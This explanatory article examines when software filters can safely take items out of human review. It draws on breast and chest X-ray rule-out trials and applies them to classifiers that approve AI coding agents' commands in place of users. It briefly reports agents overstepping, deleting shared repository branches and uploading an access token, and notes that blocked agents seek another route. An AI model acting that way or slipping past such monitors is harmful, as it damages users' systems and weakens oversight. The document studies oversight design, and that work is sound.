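# When an AI filter can safely reduce how many AI actions humans review

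## What it means to remove an item from human review

Human review is a safeguard in which a person looks at an item before anyone acts on it. The item may be an X-ray image or a command that an AI system is about to run on somebody's computer. A filter is software that decides which items a person will review. Hospitals and software companies use filters because people cannot look at everything, and most of what they do look at is harmless. A filter reduces the time reviewers spend on harmless items, but it also makes mistakes, and no reviewer will catch a harmful item that it has removed from review.

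A medical screening programme examines people who have no symptoms, so nearly all of its results are normal. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (Bernstein, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 99% of screening mammograms (breast X-rays) show no cancer. Radiologists, the doctors who read the images, therefore spend most of their screening time on normal ones. For chest X-rays, *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* reports that between 1% and 20% show disease.

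Rule-out is the medical term for clearing a case as normal without a human reader. In September 2026, the Berlin company Vara announced European certification for a system that rules out mammograms it classifies as clearly normal, according to TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist's Review* (2026). MedTech Dive reported that at least one radiologist must read each of the remaining mammograms.

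AI agents raise the same problem in software. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. An agent plans a step, acts, observes the outcome and repeats (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, 2026). Its language model only produces output. Surrounding software turns that output into actions and can hold an action back until someone approves it. An approval prompt shows the user the agent's proposed command and asks for a yes or no.

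Some of these commands do damage. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an Anthropic engineering post about its coding agent, gives examples from an internal incident log. In one case the agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code repository. In another it uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster. However, when Anthropic analysed 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions by agents, the vast majority were low-risk and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Irreversible actions aren't necessarily harmful, since an email to a customer can't be unsent but may be entirely appropriate.

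Permission prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, and users approve 97% of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those commands probably deserved approval, but such a high rate also suggests that many users click without reading, a habit known as approval fatigue. Approving each step also becomes less practical as tasks get longer. In August 2026, Anthropic began making an action classifier the default in Claude Code. This is a model that approves or blocks the agent's proposed action in place of the user.

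### Three uses of a filter

Vendors and researchers use "triage" for several different arrangements. The difference that matters for safety is how many people still look at an item after the software rates it harmless.

Some software only changes the order of the queue. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised ContaCT, Viz.ai's software for alerting specialists to scans with signs of a possible stroke. The rule that followed, the FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020), states that a device of this type "does not remove cases from a reading queue", so radiologists read as many images as before. If the software overlooks a stroke, a radiologist still reads the scan, though perhaps later than if the software had not moved other scans ahead of it. The FDA lists delay among the risks, and it can be serious for a stroke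 patient. *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms* describes the benefit as a better chance of timely diagnosis and treatment.

Software can also replace one of two reviewers. In most European breast screening, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a further discussion settles any disagreement. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) found that studies most often gave the software one of the two votes and let a second specialist decide when the software and the first specialist disagreed. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (De Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) simulated a narrower version in Aberdeen. The first reader still looked at every image, and the software replaced the second reader only when it and the first reader both saw no reason to call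 the woman back.

That remaining reader offers real protection, but less than multiplying the two error rates would suggest, because software and people tend to miss the same cancers. Bernstein and colleagues ran an AI model over 114,229 past mammograms that radiologists had already read, and compared the model's and the radiologists' results with the cancers that doctors diagnosed within a year. At one setting, the model would have cleared 223 of the cancers, and radiologists had missed 82 of those, or 37%. Of the 641 cancers the model would have retained, radiologists had missed 66, or 10%. The human check is therefore weakest on the cancers the software misses, where it is most needed, although radiologists had flagged the other 141 of the 223.

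Removing an item from human review means that no person will normally check it. In breast screening, Sossavi and colleagues use the term "gatekeeper triage" for a system in which software reports the lowest-risk mammograms as normal and radiologists read only the rest. If the software misses a woman's cancer, she receives a normal result, and no radiologist will ordinarily look at that mammogram. The cancer may be found later, through symptoms or at her next screening.

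When an action classifier approves a command, the command runs without a person reviewing it first. Someone may notice afterwards that a branch has disappeared, but too late to prevent it. Developers can still review some actions after they happen. For example, version control records each change to the files it tracks, so a developer can inspect and reverse those edits, but this doesn't help if a command has sent a password outside the company.

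The two fields treat the items that a filter retains differently. A mammogram that the software retains goes to a radiologist. An action that the classifier in Claude Code blocks usually goes back to the agent, which looks for another way to do the task. The system returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. "Retained" therefore covers both human review and a block, since in both cases the harmful item does not simply go ahead.

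When a filter removes items from human review, its miss rate limits how many harmful items the whole system can stop. If the filter sends reviewers 90% of the harmful items, they can stop at most 90%, however carefully they read. Using the filter to reorder the queue or to replace one of two reviewers doesn't impose this limit.

### One day of 10,000 actions

Suppose a company's agents propose 10,000 actions in a day, and 10 of them are harmful. A filter retains 500 actions for human review, including 9 of the harmful ones, and clears the other 9,500, including 1 harmful one. These numbers are invented for easy arithmetic.

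| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Retained for human review | 9 | 491 | 500 |
| Cleared without human review | 1 | 9,499 | 9,500 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all items that are truly harmful. If 10 out of 10,000 items are harmful, the prevalence is 0.1%. It describes the traffic, not the filter, and it depends on which items are counted. For example, Claude Code lets an agent read files without running the classifier. Counting those reads would lower the prevalence without making anything safer.

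Sensitivity is the share of harmful items that the filter keeps for human review. Here it is 9 out of 10, or 90%, and the remaining 10% are misses. The calculation uses only the "harmful" column, so the thousands of harmless actions don't affect it.

Specificity is the share of harmless items that the filter clears. In the example, it clears 9,499 of 9,990, or about 95.1%. When harmful items are this rare, specificity almost entirely determines how much work the filter saves. Reviewers read 500 actions instead of 10,000, a 95% reduction. Of those 500, 491 are false alarms and 9 are harmful, so reviewers see a harmful action about once in every 56 items instead of once in every 1,000.

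Raising a filter's sensitivity usually lowers its specificity, and vice versa. Many filters give each item a risk score, and the operator picks the score below which items go through unread. In the mammogram data of Bernstein and colleagues, a cautious cut-off cleared 36% of the images, including 49 of the 864 cancers. With the same model, a higher cut-off cleared 75% of the images, including 223 of the cancers.

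The false omission rate is the share of cleared actions that are harmful. In the example it is 1 out of 9,500, or about 0.01%. This figure is the most likely to mislead, because it looks about a thousand times smaller than the 10% miss rate even though both count the same single mistake. Both figures are correct, but the miss rate divides that mistake by the number of harmful actions, while the false omission rate divides it by the number of cleared actions.

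A low false omission rate proves little by itself when harmful actions are rare. Software that cleared 9,500 of the 10,000 actions at random would, on average, let through 9.5 of the 10 harmful ones, yet 99.9% of what it cleared would be harmless, because 99.9% of all the actions are harmless. The false omission rate should therefore be compared with the prevalence. A filter whose rate equals the prevalence sorts no better than chance, while the filter in the earlier example brings the rate down to roughly a tenth of the prevalence. The mammogram model at its higher cut-off had a false omission rate of only 0.26%, but the prevalence was 0.76%, and the model missed about a quarter of the cancers.

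The false omission rate also changes with the share of proposed actions that are harmful. Suppose the agents take on riskier work and propose 20 harmful actions a day. If the filter's sensitivity is still 90%, it retains 18 of them and clears 2. The false omission rate has doubled, and so has the number of harmful actions that nobody reviews.

Residual risk is a broader idea. The US standards agency NIST defines it in its glossary as the portion of risk that remains after security measures are in place. For a filter, that means the expected harm from all the actions that still go ahead. These include the one harmful action a day, or 365 a year, that the filter clears, and any harmful action that the filter retains but a reviewer then approves. If the reviewer wrongly approves one of the nine harmful actions the filter retains, two go ahead that day instead of one.

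Harmful actions also differ in severity, which the table does not show. When Anthropic graded harmful actions from 0 to 10, overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. Suppose, again with invented figures, that nine of the day's ten harmful actions would cost $100 each and the tenth would cost $100,000. A filter that misses one of the ten has a sensitivity of 90% whichever one it misses, but missing a $100 action leaves $100 of harm, while missing the $100,000 action leaves more than 99% of the total harm.

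A company that runs such a filter can't fill in the whole table from its reviewers' work. It knows the row totals, 500 and 9,500, and after review it also knows about the 9 harmful actions in the retained pile, if the reviewers recognised them all. It doesn't know about the 1 harmful action in the removed pile. Filling in that cell takes a reference standard, meaning the best available verdict on whether each item was truly harmful. Bernstein and colleagues had one because they worked with old records. They counted a mammogram as positive if a tissue examination confirmed cancer within 12 months, and as negative if at least 12 months of follow-up brought no such diagnosis.

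A company watching its agents today has no such records. If the filter had cleared 91 harmful actions instead of 1, its sensitivity would be 9%, but the reviewers would still see the same 9 harmful actions among the same 500. To find out how many it cleared, people have to review some of the cleared actions. A spot check does this with a random sample, but it is slow when harm is rare. If 1 of the 9,500 cleared actions is harmful, a reviewer who draws 100 of them has about a 1% chance of drawing the harmful one.

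## How sensitive the filter must be

The sensitivity that a filter needs depends on how many misses its operator can tolerate. The operator has to choose that number first, for a stated period such as a month. The number of misses to expect in the period is then:

expected misses = items × prevalence × (1 − sensitivity)

The number of items times the prevalence gives the number of harmful items, and the filter misses a share of these equal to 1 minus its sensitivity. For the company whose agents propose 10,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful, a filter with 90% sensitivity misses 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 1 harmful action a day.

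If the company can tolerate only one miss a month, it can rearrange the formula to find the sensitivity the filter needs, which is 1 − (tolerated misses / harmful actions). Its agents propose about 300 harmful actions in 30 days, so the filter can miss only 1 in 300 and needs a sensitivity of about 99.7%.

| Tolerated misses | Harmful actions in that period | Required sensitivity |
|---|---:|---:|
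| One a day | 10 | 90% |
| One a week | 70 | 98.6% |
| One a month | 300 | 99.7% |
| One a year | 3,650 | 99.97% |

Raising the filter's sensitivity from 90% to 99.7%, an increase of less than ten percentage points, means cutting the number of harmful actions it misses to about a thirtieth. The required sensitivity rises further as the company's agents propose more actions. If they propose 100,000 a day at the same prevalence, a filter with 99.7% sensitivity will miss about ten harmful actions a month instead of one.

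A fairly good filter can still miss many cases when the volume is high. AlJasmi and colleagues tested software on 1,309,443 chest X-rays of visa applicants in the United Arab Emirates, and *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* gives its sensitivity as 96.2%. Only about 1.5% of the films (19,632) were abnormal, but the software classified 749 of the abnormal films as normal.

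One miss a month is an average. If misses are independent, about 37% of months will have none and about 26% will have two or more. Misses may cluster more than this, because an agent that has misunderstood its task can repeat the same harmful command, and a filter that clears the command once will probably clear it again. The prevalence is also an estimate, and if the true prevalence is double the estimate, the expected number of misses doubles too. A company unsure of the prevalence should use the high end of its range.

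### Why a high share of correct clearances proves little

Studies often report a filter's negative predictive value, which is 100% minus the false omission rate and also makes a filter look better than it is when harm is rare. At the 0.76% prevalence in the mammogram data of Bernstein and colleagues, software that cleared every image without analysing it would score 99.24%, less than one percentage point below a perfect filter. Their model scored about 99.74% at its higher cut-off.

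This happened when Subramanian and colleagues tested a system on 1,012,851 chest X-rays in India. The system cleared 99.8% of the films, and 99.9% of those clearances were correct, but it missed 1,011 of the 3,033 abnormal films, or one in three. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* reconstructs the counts from the published rates.

The same thing happens in small samples. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review, describes an emergency department where 99.7% of the software's negative results for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) were correct. Only 4 of the 346 X-rays showed the condition, and the software found 3 of them. Marking all 346 negative would have been correct for 98.8% of them.

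### When an item is worth reviewing

The formula for expected misses counts every harmful item equally, however much damage it does. To take severity into account for a single item, the operator can compare the cost of reviewing it with the harm to expect from clearing it. The filter should clear the item when:

probability of harm × size of the harm < cost of review

The filter should therefore clear an item if its probability of being harmful is below a threshold, the cost of review divided by the size of the harm.

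Take two actions by a coding agent, again with invented figures. One edits a file under version control, so a bad edit costs about $20 of a developer's time to find and reverse. The other deletes a database with no backup, and a wrong deletion costs $100,000. Reviewing either action costs $1 of a reviewer's time. Suppose the filter gives each action a 0.1% chance of being harmful.

| | File edit (reversible) | Database deletion (irreversible) |
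|---|---:|---:|
| Harm if the action is wrong | $20 | $100,000 |
| Cost of review | $1 | $1 |
| Clear if the probability is below | 5% | 0.001% |
| Expected harm at a probability of 0.1% | $0.02 | $100 |
| Decision | Clear | Review |

The two actions are equally likely to be harmful, yet the filter should clear one and retain the other. A single threshold can't do that, because it works only if all the actions could do roughly the same damage. If the company sets 5% for everything, the filter will clear deletions with an expected harm of up to $5,000 to save $1 of review. If it sets 0.001%, reviewers will spend $1 each on edits whose expected harm is a fiftieth of a cent, and will soon go back to clicking without reading. At 0.1%, the filter will still clear deletions with an expected harm of almost $100 and retain edits with an expected harm of two cents.

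Under the rule, backups can also reduce how many actions humans review. If the company can restore the database for $500, a mistaken deletion costs less, so the threshold for deleting it rises from 0.001% to 0.2%. The filter can then clear the deletion without being any more accurate.

In this form, the rule assumes that the reviewer would catch the harm. If reviewers catch only half of the harmful actions they review, a review prevents half as much harm and the threshold doubles.

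A harder problem is that the rule needs a probability, and many filters produce a score that only ranks items. RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024) describes one such score. The software rated each X-ray from 0 to 1 for 85 kinds of finding, and the highest rating became the X-ray's score. An X-ray that scores 0.05 doesn't necessarily have a 5% chance of being abnormal. To convert scores into probabilities, the operator has to measure how often actions with a given score turn out to be harmful. This is close to impossible for a threshold of 0.001%, because 100,000 cleared actions at that level would contain only one harmful action on average. It is more practical to keep all actions of the most damaging types for human review, whatever their scores.

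The cost rule can also show whether a target for the number of misses is worth meeting. Suppose that raising the filter's sensitivity from 90% to 99.7% means reviewing 5,000 actions a day instead of 500. The 4,500 extra reviews cost $4,500 a day and prevent about 0.97 misses, which is about $4,700 per miss prevented. They are worth paying for if the average missed action does more than $4,700 of harm. How many extra reviews a real filter needs depends on how well it separates harmful items from harmless ones, which researchers have measured for chest X-rays.

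### The price in workload

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, reports a chest X-ray as normal without a radiologist when it rates the X-ray as normal with high confidence. It leaves all other X-rays to people. ChestLink was the first product to receive a European CE mark for this use, according to Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*.

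In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023) tested ChestLink on films from 1,529 patients, one each, taken at four hospitals in the Danish capital region in January 2020. As the reference standard, chest radiologists who didn't know the software's results classified 1,100 films as abnormal. ChestLink retained 1,090 of those, a sensitivity of 99.1%, but cleared only 120 of the 429 normal films, or 28%. Those 120 were 7.8% of all the films, so radiologists would still have had to read more than nine in ten.

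The saving was small because only 28% of the films were normal and ChestLink cleared only 28% of those (the matching percentages are a coincidence). RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-rays* (2023) reports that the share of all films ChestLink correctly cleared rose to 11.6% among outpatients, who have normal X-rays more often. Nearly all of an AI agent's actions are harmless, so the saving from filtering them roughly equals the filter's specificity. Even so, a filter with 28% specificity would leave people about 7,200 of the 10,000 daily actions to review.

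Nine of ChestLink's ten misses were minor findings, such as an extra rib or slight wear in the spine. The tenth was a faint pneumonia in a 44-year-old man with chest pain, and the hospital's own report had missed it too.

Radiologists make the same trade-off quite differently. The hospitals' reports correctly identified 72.3% of the abnormal films and 91.8% of the normal ones. In Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*, the researchers explain that a radiologist could probably match ChestLink's results, but that doing so would make no sense in a clinic. Calling most normal films suspicious is acceptable for a filter, because a person then reads them, but not for the last reader before treatment.

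In 2024 the same group (Plesner, Müller and colleagues) tested a different product in *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting*. AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?* identifies the product as version 2.2 of Enterprise CXR, from Annalise.ai. Two chest radiologists labelled 1,231 of the 1,961 films "remarkable" and 730 "unremarkable", which could include films with abnormalities of no clinical importance. The researchers calculated how many unremarkable films the software would clear at sensitivities of 98%, 99% and 99.9%. Diagnostic Imaging also reports a result for 95.4%.

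| Sensitivity | Unremarkable films cleared | Remarkable films missed | Extra unremarkable films to read for each further miss avoided |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 95.4% | 63.2% (about 461) | about 57 | – |
| 98.0% | 52.7% (385) | about 25 | 2.4 |
| 99.0% | 47.1% (344) | about 12 | 3.3 |
| 99.9% | 24.5% (179) | about 1 | 15 |

The last two columns follow from the published rates. They show that the number of extra films radiologists must read to prevent one miss rises steeply as sensitivity approaches 100%. Raising sensitivity from 98% to 99% gives radiologists 41 more unremarkable films to read and prevents about 12 misses. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds 165 more films, prevents about 11 misses, and nearly halves the number of films the software can clear. Under the cost rule, this last step is worthwhile if missing one remarkable film is worse than having radiologists read 15 unremarkable ones.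 That is clearly true for a tumour, but doubtful for a finding that wouldn't change the patient's treatment. The figure of 15 is rough because it is based on only about 11 prevented misses.

At a sensitivity of about 99%, the 2024 software cleared 47% of unremarkable films, whereas ChestLink had cleared 28% of normal ones. The studies treated harmless findings differently, so the difference shouldn't be credited entirely to better software. The 2023 study counted an extra rib as an abnormality, so clearing that film was a miss, while the 2024 study let the software clear films with such findings. Nash and colleagues point out that radiology has no standard definition of a normal chest X-ray, and that the definition affects how much work a filter can save. An operator who reviews agent actions must likewise decide what counts as harmful, for instance whether to include a clumsy but reversible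 edit.

### How severe the misses are

The 2024 study also tested whether software and radiologists make equally serious mistakes. Plesner and colleagues set the software's threshold so that its sensitivity matched the 87.2% sensitivity of the hospitals' written reports. The software and the reports then each missed 158 remarkable films. A chest radiologist graded every missed finding without knowing whether the software or the report had missed it. A finding was "critical" if the radiologist would immediately call the referring doctor, check that someone had already acted, or explicitly ask for follow-up imaging. It was "clinically significant" if it should lead to some action and "clinically insignificant" if it should not.

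| Grade of the missed finding | Missed by the software | Missed by the reports |
|---|---:|---:|
| Critical | 27 | 14 |
| Clinically significant | 51 | 44 |
| Clinically insignificant | 80 | 100 |

The software and the radiologists missed the same number of films, but almost twice as many of the software's misses were critical. Only the difference in critical misses was statistically significant, and one radiologist did all the grading, so the exact ratio is uncertain. In the RSNA release, Plesner attributes the difference to radiologists considering the patient's situation when they interpret a film, which the software doesn't do. Plesner concludes that software that reports films as normal by itself has to be more sensitive than a radiologist, or care will get worse.

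In the study, the software had to reach 95.4% sensitivity before its critical misses fell to 1.1% of remarkable films, the same rate as the reports. At that point its total misses had fallen by nearly two-thirds, from 158 films to about 57, but its critical misses had only halved, from 27 to about 14. Roughly a quarter of the remaining misses were therefore critical, compared with 17% before. Cutting the number of misses doesn't necessarily cut the harm in the same proportion, and an operator who tracks only sensitivity wouldn't notice if harm fell by less.

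At 98% sensitivity, the software missed two critical findings: a tumour that looked like a harmless thickening of the lung's lining, and a catheter that had possibly entered the wrong vein. At 99%, it retained both films. It missed a third critical finding, a faint rib fracture, at every threshold.

Much of the harm from missing a cancer is delay. UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays* reports a trial in which doctors diagnosed lung cancer in 558 patients. The median time to diagnosis was 38 days when both the software and the radiologist had classified the X-ray as abnormal, and 177 days when neither had detected the cancer. A perfect filter wouldn't remove the whole 139-day gap, because X-rays reveal only about four in five lung cancers. The gap still gives a sense of how much harm to put into the cost rule, which is far more for a growing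 tumour than for an extra rib.

### Larger and newer tests

The Danish results are now fairly old, and they came from fewer than 2,000 films each. Two British studies have since covered many more.

In December 2024, Sonam Vadera of University Hospital Birmingham and colleagues presented results for ChestLink on 82,761 X-rays, according to AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*. The software cleared 9,821 of them, or about 12%. Clinicians had reported an abnormality on 426 of those, and the researchers judged 15 of these disagreements clinically significant. Clinicians had called 37,048 of all the X-rays normal. Assuming they had reported an abnormality on all the others, ChestLink's sensitivity was about 99.1%, the same as in Denmark. It cleared about a quarter of the normal X-rays, also close to the Danish result. Oxipit advertises that ChestLink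 can automate up to 40% of normal X-rays, well above the share in either study.

*AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a 12-month silent trial at five National Health Service hospital sites, in which software analysed new cases as they came in but staff didn't act on its output. The trial used a later version of the Annalise.ai product, 2.38, on 63,083 films. Its sensitivity was 97% and its specificity 35%, and it cleared 12,422 films, or 20%. In the 2024 study, the earlier version had cleared 52.7% of unremarkable films at a higher sensitivity. These figures alone don't establish that the product got worse, because the patients and the reference standard differed. In Denmark two radiologists labelled every film afresh, while the British team compared the software with existing reports, which a language program had sorted into normal and abnormal.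 Experts who reviewed the disagreements set aside 412 errors in that program's labels. A hospital planning its workload would still be wise to use the lower figure, 20%, since it comes from a year of routine cases.

The experts found 31 clinically significant misses. Storey and colleagues give the rate as 0.05%, which divides 31 by all 63,083 films, including the 50,661 that the software left for radiologists. Among the films the software cleared, the rate was 0.25%, or 1 in 400. The comparable figure for ChestLink in Birmingham was 15 in 9,821, or about 1 in 650. These last two rates divide by the number of cleared films, whereas the miss rate in the formula divides by the number of films with a clinically significant abnormality. Both are also likely to be too low, because an error counted only if the original report had mentioned the finding. If the software and the radiologist both overlooked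 a tumour, their results matched, so no expert checked the film.

The silent trial also shows that a far more sensitive filter can have a lower negative predictive value. Only 94% of the British software's clearances agreed with the reports, compared with 99.9% for the Indian system, which missed a third of all abnormal films. The British figure was lower because nearly half of the films were abnormal, compared with 0.3% of the Indian ones.

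Other hospital tests fall in a similar range. Smith (2023), who worked for the software company behold.ai, reports that one product removes 20% of chest X-rays from the reading queue. Nash and colleagues found specificities between 28% and 67% in studies with sensitivities above 99%.

A filter won't necessarily sort almost perfectly just because most of the people being screened are healthy. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* pooled 11 studies and found a sensitivity of 99.9% and a specificity of 100% in the general-population group, compared with 96.2% and 70% in the hospital group. But the general-population figures depend heavily on one study, by the review's own team in Moscow, which recorded no false alarms among 315,201 normal films. The other two general-population studies did much worse on one measure or the other. A Korean system had a sensitivity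 of 97.2% but cleared only 47.9% of normal films, and an Indian system cleared nearly all normal films but had a sensitivity of 66.7%.

Performance varies as much between products as between populations. EMJ's *Lung Cancer AI Detection Accuracy Varied Across Models* reports a British comparison of commercial chest X-ray tools in which sensitivity for lung cancer ranged from 20.8% to 77.8%, and specificity from 58.9% to 98.4%. The tools were used to detect one disease and weren't tuned to clear normal films, so their sensitivities are weak evidence of how well they would perform at rule-out. But the range is wide enough that a hospital can't use a figure from another product, or from the same product at another threshold.

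## Medical screening that clears cases without a human reader

The AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, compared two ways of running an entire breast screening programme, whereas the chest X-ray tests compared software with radiologists one film at a time. In one of the two programmes, software cleared nearly two-thirds of the exams without a radiologist reading them (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026, *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*).

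### The Córdoba trial

The trial covered 31,301 women who came for routine screening between March 2022 and January 2024. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, a summary of the paper, gives the design and the counts. Each woman's exam went through both a standard strategy and an AI strategy. Under the standard strategy, two radiologists read the exam without AI. Under the AI strategy, a program called Transpara first gave the exam a risk score from 1 to 10 and cleared those with scores of 1 to 7 as normal. Two radiologists read the exams with scores of 8 to 10, with the software's findings available to help them.

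The standard readers looked at every exam, so no woman depended on the software alone. Because both strategies covered the same women, the results can't be due to one group being healthier.

| | Standard double reading | AI strategy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Exams that radiologists read | 31,301 | 11,384 |
| Total readings | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
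| Women recalled for more tests | 4.8% (about 1,500) | 5.5% (about 1,720) |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 13.2% | 13.2% |

The AI strategy cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6% and found 15.2% more cancers (95% confidence interval 6.6% to 24.4%). The trial defined noninferior as no more than 5% worse in relative terms, and the AI strategy did not meet that standard on recalls. The recall rate rose by 14.8%, and even the low end of the confidence interval, 9.0%, was above the limit. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the recall rate was noninferior, which contradicts the trial's abstract.

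The extra recalls came from the radiologists who read the retained exams with the software's help and recalled about 15% of those women. Clearing exams can't have caused the increase, since a woman whose exam the software clears isn't recalled. The programme's rules may have contributed. According to *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*, Córdoba recalls a woman if either reader asks for it, with no discussion to settle disagreements. A mark on the image that worries one radiologist is therefore enough for a recall.

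The results also differed between the two kinds of exam. About 17,300 women had ordinary digital mammograms. Among them, detection rose by 1.6 per 1,000 and the recall rate rose by 1.3 percentage points. The other 14,000 had tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into a stack of thin slices. Detection and recall hardly changed in that group, although the workload fell by about as much as in the first group.

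### Cancers among the cleared exams

The software cleared 19,917 exams, and the standard readers found cancer in 11 of them. That is a false omission rate of 0.055%, or about 1 in 1,800. The standard readers found cancer in 0.63% of all exams, more than ten times the rate among the cleared ones.

Eleven is a minimum because, like the counts in the British chest X-ray studies, it leaves out any cancers that both the software and the readers missed. Some probably exist, since radiologists using the software found 54 cancers in the retained exams that the standard readers missed, and nobody read the cleared exams with the software's help. In the mammogram data of Bernstein and colleagues, radiologists had missed 37% of the cancers that the model would have cleared at its higher cut-off. If the same share applied in Córdoba, the software would have cleared about 17 cancers, or 1 in 1,100 exams.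 This estimate is rough because Córdoba had two readers for every exam and the cut-offs differed.

The same gap affects the filter's sensitivity. The fairer estimate uses the 198 cancers found by the standard readers, who looked at both groups of exams in the same way. The software retained 187 of those, a sensitivity of 94.4%. Counting all 252 cancers found by the two strategies raises the figure to 95.6% (241 of 252), but this overstates the sensitivity because the 54 extra cancers could only be found among the exams the software retained.

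Nine of the 11 cancers were in tomosynthesis exams. Based on the workload figures for each kind of exam, that is about 1 in 1,000 cleared tomosynthesis exams, compared with 1 in 5,400 cleared mammograms. If the two kinds of exam carried equal risk, a split at least this uneven in that direction would occur only about 2% of the time. The number of cancers is small, but a programme that uses tomosynthesis shouldn't rely on the combined rate of 1 in 1,800.

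ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, reports in *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) that 91% of these cancers, which matches 10 out of 11, had each been spotted by only one of the two standard readers. They were therefore hard to see, and a programme with a single reader would have missed about half of them anyway.

The company also compares 11 cancers missed with Transpara to 54 missed without AI, but it should compare 24 to 54. The AI strategy missed 24 cancers that the standard readers found: 11 in exams the software cleared, and 13 in exams it retained, in which the radiologists using it saw no reason for concern.

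### How a higher total can conceal losses

The AI strategy changed two things at once. It removed low-risk exams from human review, and it gave radiologists help with the rest. The change in cancers found was:

54 gained − 13 lost in retained exams − 11 lost in cleared exams = 30 more cancers

All of the gain came from the exams that people still read. Clearing exams could only miss cancers, and here it missed at least 11. A programme that looked only at its total detections would see a 15% rise and might conclude that clearing exams was harmless. But the total would still have risen if the software had cleared 40, rather than 11, of the cancers that the standard readers found.

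A programme could also use AI to help radiologists without letting it clear exams. If two radiologists had also read the 19,917 low-scoring exams in the ordinary way, the programme would have found 239 cancers instead of 228. That would have taken 39,834 more readings, or about 3,600 for each additional cancer, while standard double reading took about 316 readings per cancer. With one reader for the low-scoring exams, the programme could expect to find about six of the 11 additional cancers, at roughly 3,300 readings each. Under the cost rule, clearing is the better choice if radiologists can do more good with 3,300 readings elsewhere than by finding one more cancer this way, which may well be the case in a programme short of radiologists.

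Simulations on old records can isolate the effect of clearing because they keep the radiologists' original decisions for every exam the AI doesn't clear, so detection can only fall or stay the same. Sossavi and colleagues include one such simulation from Malmö, Sweden, which used the same version of Transpara and a cut-off chosen to clear about half of 14,772 tomosynthesis exams. Detection fell from 8.60 to 8.19 per 1,000, a loss of about 6 of 127 cancers. Recalls also fell, from 3.60% to 2.81%, so about 117 fewer women would have gone back for tests.

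In an American simulation, also included in their review, researchers set the cut-off so that the software kept for human reading every cancer that radiologists had found in a validation set. On 26,540 other exams, the software still cleared one of about 173 cancers. A cut-off that misses nothing in one set of cases can therefore miss something in another.

### A trial that kept one reader

The number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled screening, is a better measure of screening than the number of cancers it finds. The AI strategy in Córdoba, for example, found 10% more invasive cancers but 35% more carcinomas in situ, which haven't spread into surrounding tissue and don't always become dangerous. Interval cancers include those that readers overlooked and fast-growing ones that weren't yet visible at screening.

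The Córdoba trial applied both strategies to every woman, so it can't compare interval cancers between the two. Following the 19,917 women with cleared exams would still be useful, because any interval cancers among them would show by how much the count of 11 is too low.

The Swedish MASAI trial could compare screening strategies because it assigned each woman to one at random. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports the full results for about 105,900 women. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, the AI system Transpara scored each exam from 1 to 10. One radiologist read exams with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, so every exam still had a human reader. This reduced readings by 44%, according to the trial's interim results.

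| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Women followed up | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers within two years | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |

Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but this was a difference of 11 cases, which could easily be due to chance. The counts are compatible with anything from about a third fewer interval cancers to nearly a fifth more. This is good evidence that replacing the second reader for most exams did no great harm, but weaker evidence that it helped.

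MASAI isn't direct evidence for removing the last reader. Jessie Gommers, the first author, said the study doesn't support replacing health professionals, because at least one radiologist still has to read each exam. The rate of 1.55 per 1,000 reflects whatever those radiologists caught among the low-scoring exams. To estimate from MASAI how many cancers would be missed without any reader, researchers would have to count the cancers that single readers found at each low score. If there were very few, the reader was adding little at those scores.

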